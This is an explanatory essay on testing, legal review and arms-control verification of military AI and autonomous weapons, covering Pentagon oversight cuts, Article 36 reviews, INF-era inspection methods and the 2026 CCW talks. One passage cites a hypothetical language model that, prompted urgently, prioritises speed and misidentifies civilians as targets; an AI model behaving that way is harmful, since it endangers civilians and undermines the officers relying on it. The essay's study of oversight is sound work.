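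The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". One gap was in electronic warfare, which matters because jamming is among the main threats to drones. The end of contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Scanlon (2026) explains in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office's senior civilian deputies had held a standing roughly equal to a two-star general, and that more junior staff now do their work. Junior officials will find it harder to tell a general that a favoured weapon has failed.

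GAO identified a risk but no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. This is weaker evidence than a list of failures, but the absence of known cases is not very reassuring, because an office that has stopped looking at a weapon will not find its faults.

GAO was also concerned about the *middle tier of acquisition*, a route for fielding new equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them. DOT&E staff feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The cuts may not fully explain why the office oversaw so few efforts, because the law does not explicitly put them under its oversight. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should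 do so.

### The AI strategy and the presidential memorandum

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further than the cuts by treating testing itself as a possible obstacle. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding that it wants to eliminate. The strategy sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but because the directive is policy and not law, the board could, on a literal reading, waive the directive's senior review too.

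The strategy also calls for the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This target covers general-purpose models from commercial laboratories, such as the language models used for planning. It would not apply to the example drone's classifier, but it could apply to a language model that turns a commander's orders into search areas. If a thorough evaluation took six weeks, soldiers would be using the model for nearly two weeks before the results came in. The strategy accepts this risk, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

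In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) repeated the call for speed but made "assurance" one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its demanding definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". The memorandum also told the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, working through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard TEVV methods for AI within 120 days, by 3 October.

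Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing some old rules but argue that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate the models it now adopts so quickly. They criticise NSPM-11 for demanding assurance without naming an office to provide it or allocating money for it. The first criticism is only partly fair, since the memorandum does assign the work on standard test methods. The second is stronger, since the memorandum plans a test range for national security AI only if Congress provides the funds. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to NSPM-11, but it comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum.

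The best argument from critics of hurried testing is that it could slow adoption. If nobody has worked out when a model fails, soldiers will discover its failures in use and may stop using it, even for tasks it does well.

Staffing figures support the concern about capacity. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a GAO report of 14 October 2026, which found that the Pentagon division in charge of "responsible AI" had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. Not all the posts are testing jobs, but with three people in this division, the department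 will struggle to check many new models every month.

### The end of public test reports

DOT&E sends Congress an annual report on the weapons it has assessed, and for decades anyone could read an unclassified version. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon described this as a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools on the reports to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News.

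The worry is reasonable, because a report may mention that one radio is easy to jam, and software can now combine thousands of such remarks in minutes. But removing the old reports does little to prevent this, since anyone who wanted them has had years to copy them. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still available at their old addresses, and has published its own copies. The argument applies better to future reports, where the Pentagon could leave out particular weaknesses and still publish whether a weapon had passed.

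Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they cite a law that requires the director to give Congress a version without classification or distribution controls. POGO adds that another law requires the Pentagon to make such reports public, and considers their removal an apparent violation.

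Much of an independent tester's influence comes from having its advice published. An official who fields a weapon against that advice has to defend the choice if voters and journalists can read it. The official can ignore the advice much more easily when only the Pentagon and a few committees have access to it.

### Speed, cost and the risk of waiting

Hegseth has given a clear reason for accepting less testing: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers may die because a weapon they need is still being tested.

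A hypothetical example shows where this argument is strong. Suppose an army at war can launch 100 drones a month for a year. It can field the drone now with a hit rate of 60%, or spend six months on tests and repairs and then field it with a hit rate of 80%. Fielding it now gives 720 hits by the end of the year, while waiting gives 480. The early drones could also improve during the war, which would widen the gap.

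The same calculation favors waiting when it counts mistaken attacks. If 2% of the early drones strike a civilian vehicle, but only 0.5% of the later ones do, the army that fields the drone now hits 24 civilian vehicles and the army that waits hits three. The case for speed is therefore good when the likely failure is a miss and the alternative is to have no weapon, but much weaker when the likely failure is an attack on the wrong target. It is also weaker in peacetime, when an army loses no hits by testing for six months, though nobody can be sure how long peace will last.

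The cost argument is less convincing. The promised saving of $300 million a year is about 0.02% of the Pentagon's proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, and one serious fault discovered after mass production could cancel out several years of savings. The Office of Senator Warren cites GAO's finding that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation. If the testing office duplicated the armed services' own work, such an analysis should not have been hard to produce.

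Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that former senior officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared losing an independent voice. A legal commentary on the AI strategy, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, objects to the assumption that speed and oversight are opposites and argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception".

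The conflict is partly about timing, because testing delays a weapon most when testers arrive at the end and find a fault in a finished design. An earlier GAO review found that Pentagon policies for most weapon spending largely did not reflect the practice of involving testers early and testing repeatedly. DOT&E now wants to find faults earlier, which could save time without giving up independence. But testers would have to attend many more meetings, and the office has far fewer people to send.

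### What lawyers review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds more than 170 states, but not the United States, Israel or India. The United States does conduct legal reviews under its own policies. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, may require something similar. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, sees growing agreement that all states must at least make sure they can use a weapon lawfully. Kwik adds that few states implement the duty to review weapons, and few of those are open about how they do it.

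Reviewers usually ask whether

- a treaty already bans the weapon
- it causes injury or suffering that serves no military purpose
- soldiers can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects
- it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

For a rifle, a lawyer can answer most of these from the design and the ammunition. The example drone's explosive charge is equally ordinary, but the answer to the third question depends on the classifier, so the lawyer needs test data. The outcome can depend on which data the lawyer sees. In the earlier base-rate example, 99% of the vehicles flagged on the test range were targets, but only about a third of those flagged in the search area were. A lawyer who saw only the first figure would probably approve a drone that would mostly attack the wrong vehicles where it was meant to be used.

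Even with complete data, reviewers face a difficult judgement, because the law sets no maximum error rate. They can attach conditions to an approval, such as forbidding unconfirmed attacks wherever there is civilian traffic. Engineers then also have to test whether the drone will obey such a condition.

Verbruggen worked on this problem five years before her chapter on TEVV, when she and Vincent Boulanin wrote *Article 36 Reviews*, a 2017 SIPRI study of the difficulties that emerging technologies pose for such reviews. Testing matters to these reviews because a lawyer who cannot get trustworthy test results for a learned system has little basis for a legal opinion on it.

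In *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Boulanin told the British parliamentary Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that legal reviews act as a brake on military AI, and that civilian companies do not face such a brake to the same extent. This is true where a state takes its reviews seriously, but few states seem to conduct them, so they probably restrain only a minority of the world's armed forces.

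At the same hearing, Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office doubted that proven methods existed for testing systems that can respond differently each time. The example drone's classifier should always give the same image the same scores, but no two flights produce exactly the same images, so the lawyer still depends on how well the testers chose the test conditions.

### When a system changes after its review

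Many states once treated the legal review as a single step just before a weapon entered service, but some now repeat it. Kwik quotes British rules that call for reviews at key milestones in procurement and again when a system's use or capability changes. Australia requires a new review when it modifies an existing weapon. Similarly, under Directive 3000.09, approval from an earlier senior review does not cover a new variant if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ".

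It is hard to decide which changes to a learned system count as substantial. Suppose the army retrains the example drone every month, and each update changes the classifier's answer for only 1% of images. No single update looks important, but after two years the classifier could disagree with the version the lawyers approved on up to 24% of images. A simple safeguard would be to compare every update with the approved version rather than last month's.

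The extreme case is a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Boulanin and other researchers warned in 2020, in a passage Kwik quotes, that such learning could make a legal review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". Kwik thinks people often overstate this concern, because small adjustments to a network's settings need not change its behaviour much. That is true, but finding out whether they have changed it requires testing the weapon again.

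### Kwik's case for repeated assessment

A more awkward problem arises when the system has not changed. Kwik imagines autonomous drones that pass extensive tests and then kill several civilians over a month, because the pattern on a traditional garment confuses their software from a certain angle. In a second example, officers use a language model to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, which leads the model to put speed ahead of accuracy and wrongly identify civilians as targets.

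In both cases the fault was already there when the reviewers gave their approval, but people can now know about it. Most rules on repeating reviews would not apply, because they require a new review only when the weapon or its use is modified. Belgium may be an exception. Its rules, which Kwik quotes, require a new assessment when relevant new information becomes available after a review. Read literally, that would cover the discovery of an old fault.

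Kwik proposes that states treat every approval as provisional. Reviewers would continue their work after a weapon enters service, collect data on its use instead of waiting for complaints, and revise their conclusions quickly. They might forbid the drones from flying in regions where people wear the garment. Kwik considers it reasonable to withdraw approval of the language model altogether, since a model that reacts to urgency might also react to other moods.

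Lawyers at a ministry would probably take longer than a month to do this, so Kwik wants commanders to share reports in the meantime. Suppose twelve platoons each have one mistaken killing, so each commander sees only a single accident. If the platoons pool their reports, they may find that all twelve victims wore the same kind of garment, which only one resident in ten wears. The chance of that happening by coincidence is one in a trillion, and the commanders can stop the flights without understanding the classifier. Kwik also suggests designing systems to record all their inputs and outputs, as flight recorders do on aircraft. A one-way drone would have to transmit its record before impact, which it cannot do if the enemy is jamming its radio.

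The proposal goes beyond existing law, as Kwik acknowledges. Article 36 refers to the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, and it is hard to read a duty to keep reviewing the weapon afterwards into that wording. Continuous monitoring would also be expensive, especially for smaller armed forces. The scheme also assumes that states act in good faith, since a state that didn't want to learn about civilian deaths could set up the procedure and then collect no data.

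Even a conscientious state would learn about some faults only after people had died. Kwik accepts that the first accidents may be unavoidable and aims to prevent them from happening again. That is sensible for faults that no reasonable test would have found, but it could become an excuse for skipping tests that would have found other faults. Kwik guards against this by presenting repeated assessment as an addition to the usual tests and reviews, not a replacement.

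Kwik's proposal resembles the Pentagon's AI strategy, which also calls for learning from use and for gathering soldiers' feedback "within days not years". The strategy would measure how quickly the military deploys AI, how much soldiers use it and how it affects their missions. The drones in Kwik's example could have scored well on those measures despite killing civilians. Kwik would also count those deaths and give somebody the authority to ground the drones.

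## Arms control verification and how it works

Treaty partners can't assume the good faith that Kwik's scheme requires. A foreign inspector visiting the owner of the example drone has to consider that the owner may have hidden other drones, altered records or planned a tour that avoids certain buildings.

The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a panel of government experts, describes arms control verification as gathering and analysing information to reach "a judgement as to whether a party is complying with its obligations". These obligations usually come from a treaty but can also come from a UN Security Council decision.

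### From the rule to the response

Take the hypothetical treaty that allows each side 500 drones and forbids any that attack people. Arms control verification would involve six steps:

1. The treaty sets out the *obligation*, including what counts as a drone.
2. Each side makes a *declaration* that lists its drones and the places where it builds and keeps them.
3. Each side *monitors* the other from outside, for instance with satellites.
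4. Inspectors visit the declared places and compare what they find with the list.
5. Each government judges whether the other has complied.
6. A government that finds a violation responds. It may ask for an explanation, demand a correction or, in the extreme, leave the treaty.

The later steps depend on the first, which is agreeing on a definition of what is limited. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. The treaty contained no agreed definition of those warheads, so each side declared its own number, and even inspectors with access to every base would not have known what to count.

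Careful treaty wording can also make inspectors' work much easier. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required both sides to keep their remaining intermediate-range missiles at listed sites or in transit between them, and each transit had to end within 25 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation, regardless of how many missiles that side had. Under a similar rule for drones, an inspector who found a single drone in an unlisted barn would have found a violation, whether the owner had 499 drones or 700.

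Monitoring only collects facts. A satellite photograph might show 520 drone-shaped objects at a base, some of which could be decoys or wrecks. Analysts try to identify them, and political leaders then decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation. Woolf calls this decision "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". The US-Russian nuclear treaties set up no international body to rule on disputes, so each government judged the other's compliance and raised its concerns in a joint commission. The UN panel leaves the final judgement to member states even when an international organisation inspects.

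Agencies of the same government can disagree about the same data. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. Their estimates depended on a correction for the different geology of the two countries' test sites. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that in 1987 the American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. President Reagan broke the tie by declaring a "likely" violation. In 1988 American experts took measurements at the Soviet test site, and in 1990 the United States withdrew the charge. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, believes that politics influenced the original finding. The case also shows that giving inspectors access can help an accused state by clearing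 it of a false charge.

A real violation may have little military significance. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required each side to build large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one being built near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia. According to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience, and the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors. The United States pursued the case anyway, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The accusation was also politically useful to the Reagan administration, which was defending a missile defence programme that was incompatible with the same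 treaty.

### How much certainty is enough

No treaty partner can expect to detect every violation, so negotiators must decide which ones they need to detect, and how soon. Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when the INF talks began in 1981, gave the best-known answer. He told the Senate that if the other side exceeded a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit from it.

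Nitze's test depends on both how well a state can inspect and how quickly it can respond. Suppose a state secretly builds 50 drones a month above its limit and would seriously endanger its neighbour once it had 600 extra drones, after 12 months. If the neighbour needs five months to strengthen its air defences, it must discover the violation by the end of the seventh month, when there are 350 extra drones. If it needs 13 months, even discovering the violation on the first day would be too late, so better inspections would not help.

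Nitze thought the INF Treaty passed the test even though the Soviet Union might be able to hide missiles. In a December 1987 speech, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he argued that the United States would notice if the Soviets tested hidden missiles, trained troops to use them or maintained bases for them, and that without those activities the missiles would not be a significant force. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, similarly told the Senate that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective military force, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The argument is strong for large missiles that need flight tests and special bases, but weaker for small drones, because crews could train openly on permitted ones.

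American officials also disagreed about what to call the standard. In the 1970s they considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lenient and demanded "effective verification", which would also cover violations that posed no military risk but called for a political response. Woolf observes that the two standards looked much alike when officials testified for a treaty. Nitze's test, which he offered as a definition of "effective", closely matches the older meaning of "adequate". The difference became clearer in 1992, when Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations". The UN's 1988 principles ask for arms control verification that is both "adequate and effective" (Hinderstein, 2003, *Principles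 of Verification*).

A good argument for the stricter standard is that a state that gets away with small violations may try larger ones. But small violations are often just mistakes. An official American report listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. In one, the Soviets briefly parked missiles just outside two sites where they were going to destroy them. Hafemeister considers none of the six militarily significant and attributes most of them to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. It makes sense to look for minor violations and raise them in a joint commission, as the two sides did, without treating each one as a reason to abandon the treaty.

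Critics on the American right also objected that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so the Soviets had kept their gains. The UN panel agrees that deterrence requires "clear and assured consequences". Adding inspectors cannot provide these consequences, which depend on what governments are willing to do.

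### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Each side declared its missiles and sites and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the initial numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return to former missile sites at short notice.

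The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It did not cover the SS-25, which was also mobile but had one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, so inspectors would have to check that no banned missiles remained at sites where permitted ones were kept. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on its launch vehicle, and American negotiators worried that such a canister might contain an SS-20.

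*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls the two missiles externally identical. The treaty's wording is more cautious, allowing a new missile to have one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. The distinction made little difference to an inspector looking at a closed canister.

Opening every canister would have settled the matter, but it would also have given the Americans a close look at one of the Soviet Union's newest strategic missiles. The two sides agreed to measure neutrons instead. Nuclear warheads emit fast neutrons that pass through a canister's wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure:

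- In the summer of 1989 an American team measured missiles of both types at two Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
- At later inspections, the team measured each canister from the outside while the escorts watched and recorded the same data.
- If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If not, the Soviets had to open the canister.
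- Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The 50% margin left room for ordinary variation between detectors and warheads without letting a fully armed SS-20 through. If three warheads gave roughly three times the reading of one, an SS-20's reading would be 200% above the SS-25 benchmark.

Opening a canister at random compensated for a weakness in the method. The detector responds to warheads, not to the missile underneath them, so an SS-20 with only one warhead might have produced an acceptable reading. If one canister in nine hid such a missile, opening one at random would have an 11% chance of finding it on a single visit and a 69% chance of finding it at least once over ten visits.

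Inspections under the treaty ended in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and withdrew in August 2019. However, American intelligence had detected the missile without inspections, so the process failed at the response stage. According to Podvig and Woolf, success in such disputes depends mainly on whether both governments still want the treaty.

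### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors seldom have time to examine every weapon. Suppose the drone's owner declares 100 drones, 10 of them break a rule, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that the first drone they choose is compliant is 90 in 100. If it is, the chance for the second is 89 in 99, and so on down to 71 in 81 for the twentieth. The chance of choosing only compliant drones is the product of these fractions:

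(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (71/81) ≈ 0.095

The inspectors therefore have about a 90% chance of drawing at least one violator. Their chances depend heavily on how many there are:

| Violators among 100 drones | Chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 99% |

Sampling is good at finding widespread cheating but often misses an isolated case. That is acceptable under Nitze's test, since one illegal drone is unlikely to be militarily significant. Inspecting 25 drones instead of 20 would raise the chance of finding at least one of ten violators to 95%. The total number of drones matters little. If the owner had 500 drones and 50 of them broke the rule, a sample of 20 would still include a violator 88% of the time.

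The calculation assumes that the declaration is complete. If the owner keeps the ten violating drones in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors will find none of them at the declared base, even if they examine every drone there.

In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. The United States had not known that East Germany had them. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect and had not declared them, so American inspectors could have counted every declared missile correctly and still missed all 72. The United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. But Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the missiles that the United States controlled jointly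 with West Germany.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that an early nuclear inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and inspectors now follow up tips from national intelligence agencies and investigate suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which is encouraging, though undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

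The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a violator on sight. If they did so only half the time, their chance of finding at least one of the ten would fall from 90% to 66%. If they did so a tenth of the time, it would fall to 18%. Inspectors might easily spot a drone with an illegally large warhead, but one that differed only in its software would look exactly like the others.

Finally, the inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, and the owner must not have time to swap drones. For short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty, the host had to get the inspectors to the site within nine hours.

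### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the first has an inspectorate. Members of the chemical convention declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors make routine visits to chemical plants and have watched members destroy their declared stockpiles. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site at short notice, which the suspected member has no right to refuse.

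In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection. The UN panel notes that under some agreements states treat such inspections as highly sensitive and hardly ever use them. The possibility of one may still deter some cheating, but states have less reason to fear it after decades in which nobody has demanded one. Inspections also didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

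The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, relies on its members to report on their own activities. The UN collects and circulates the reports, but no inspectors check them. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of inspection mechanisms and the depth of access. The Biological Weapons Convention received 18.8, compared with 53.7 for the INF Treaty and 58.7 for START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure a treaty's provisions, not its results. The paper attributes low scores like the Convention's more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons.

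Biological weapons are also hard to inspect for. The same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, and a state can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, so inspectors learn little by counting containers. Negotiators drafted an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of its companies and biodefence programme at risk.

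The absence of inspections has had serious consequences. The Soviet Union, a founding member of the convention, ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years afterwards, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. The lack of inspections also harms honest states, because a government falsely accused over a laboratory has no agreed way to clear itself. The Soviet Union was able to clear itself over nuclear testing when American experts measured explosions at its test site.

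A treaty without inspections can still be worth having. It sets a public rule, so a state that wants the weapons has to develop them in secret, which is slower and more expensive. The UN panel advises states to consider going ahead by "other appropriate means" when they cannot verify an agreement with confidence. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended the Moscow Treaty's lack of inspections by arguing that neither side had an interest in evading it, since both had already planned the reductions. That reasoning is sound when cheating brings no advantage, but much weaker when a secret violation could win a war.

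### Access and secrecy

More effective inspections usually require more access, which reveals more secrets. Nitze acknowledged that only inspections at any time and in any place could offer hope of finding every hidden missile. The United States did not want them because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right on American territory. Companies also worry that an inspector in a chemical plant might learn a valuable production process. VCDNP therefore lists being "acceptable to all parties" as a requirement for arms control verification, alongside feasibility and effectiveness.

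Disputes over procedures can interrupt a working verification system. American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory used an X-ray machine to check what was leaving. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets refused to let them scan missiles because they objected to the procedures. The scans resumed after the two sides changed the procedures.

*Managed access* is a compromise in which inspectors enter a site but the host may protect things unrelated to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. If a site has many buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to choose some at random to inspect. A host could also use each of these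 protections to hide a violation. A cover over a machine may conceal a trade secret or a weapon, so the host has to offer some other evidence that there is no weapon under it.

A measuring device can reduce the conflict further by showing only a yes or a no. Suppose inspectors need to confirm that a container holds at least a certain mass of plutonium. Detailed radiation measurements could reveal how the host designs its warheads. An *information barrier* uses hardware and software to process the measurements inside a closed box, and shows the inspectors only a green light if the mass meets the threshold or a red light if it doesn't.

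Confirming that an object is not nuclear is easier, because there is no warhead design to protect. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, designed neutron detectors for the INF Treaty, and inspectors later used them for this purpose under START and New START. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a trial of a similar approach at a former Swiss air defence site that stood in for a nuclear weapons store. The team used radiation measurements to confirm that the inspected items were non-nuclear.

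Both sides have to trust the device. The host may fear that it secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green every time. According to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, Russian experts examined a new generation of detectors for 30 days before Russia accepted them for New START. The inspectors can test the device on objects that should turn the light red. The two sides can also build several identical devices and let the inspectors pick one at random for the inspection and another to take apart at home. The host then can't know which device to rig. It also keeps the device that measured its warheads.

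## Checking compliance with limits on AI weapons

No treaty yet sets limits specifically on autonomous weapons, so inspectors have no compliance to check. Governments have discussed such limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

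The review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 needed consensus, and this determined its outcome. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The conference therefore told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

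Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the wording was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, it used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions. The experts could in principle still draft a strict protocol, and the Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward". But voluntary guidance needs no inspectors, so governments have little reason to work on inspections until they know whether the rules will be binding.

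### What the experts have agreed

The experts can build on a report they adopted on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines this description in detail.

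An earlier draft from the expert group (GGE on LAWS), *Rolling text* (2025), describes what human control could involve. Under this draft, states should limit a system's autonomous attacks by target type, area, duration and number. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission without human involvement, and that people can deactivate it in time. In the example drone, the short program between the classifier and the explosive charge already enforces some of these limits.

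According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft called for testing in realistic and varied conditions and for adequately predictable and reliable target selection. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep two safeguards in the late draft: assurances that only a human can change a system's targets, and the ability to deactivate the system.

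Among further changes in the last week, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a meeting transcript. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The corresponding paragraph in the December draft said that states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The removal matters for arms control verification because inspectors usually visit factories and storage sites. Without an obligation covering production or storage, they would have no violation to look for there.

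The December draft has no provision for states to check one another. Each state reviews its own weapons and investigates its own incidents, and any exchange of practices is voluntary. The chair's outline of the adopted elements, recorded in the United Nations preparatory meeting transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, doesn't mention inspections either. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide on the forms and methods of human control, which would leave foreign inspectors without a common standard to apply.

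The agreed description of an autonomous weapon would also cause problems for inspectors. The chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The example drone would therefore probably count as autonomous even with its "confirm before attack" setting switched on, because its crew could switch it off. Inspectors would not have to find out how the crew had used the setting, but the description would also cover many weapons that soldiers normally operate with human approval.

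Even counting autonomous weapons becomes difficult when they are part of a network. One aircraft may find a tank, a computer elsewhere may identify it, and whichever drone is nearest may attack. EJIL: Talk! points out that the combination that makes up the autonomous weapon can change with the circumstances and may be impossible to determine in advance. An inspector with a list of 500 drones would not know whether to add the aircraft and the computer.

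Whether a system fits the description can also depend on the crew's orders. The chair distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have selected and a category of targets from which the system itself chooses. A drone sent to attack "the four tanks by the bridge" might fall outside the description, while the same drone sent to attack any armoured vehicle in the area would fall within it. An inspector could not tell from examining the drone which order it would receive.

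### What an inspector could observe

A future treaty could limit autonomous weapons in many ways. Four possible rules show how much the choice affects arms control verification.

| Possible rule | What an inspector could observe | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No attack without human approval | A radio link and a control station with an approval button | Whether anyone pressed the button before a particular attack |
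| No targeting of people | The warhead and the categories in the classifier shown to the inspector | Another version of the classifier with a "person" category |
| A cap on numbers or range | Drones at declared sites, deliveries from factories, battery size | Drones at undeclared sites |
| A duty to test | Test ranges, flights and dated reports | Whether the tests were demanding |

*Human approval* is the hardest to check, because it takes a moment and leaves no physical trace on the weapon. A drone that chose its targets after launch would clearly break the rule if it had no radio receiver or control cable, but if it had a receiver, a person might have approved the target. Even if a drone hits a tank while a defender is jamming all radio signals, a person may have approved the attack. Germany's HX-2, for example, flies the last part of its attack by itself after a pilot has confirmed the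 target. The hit could show that the attack was autonomous only if the jamming had begun before the tank came into the drone's view.

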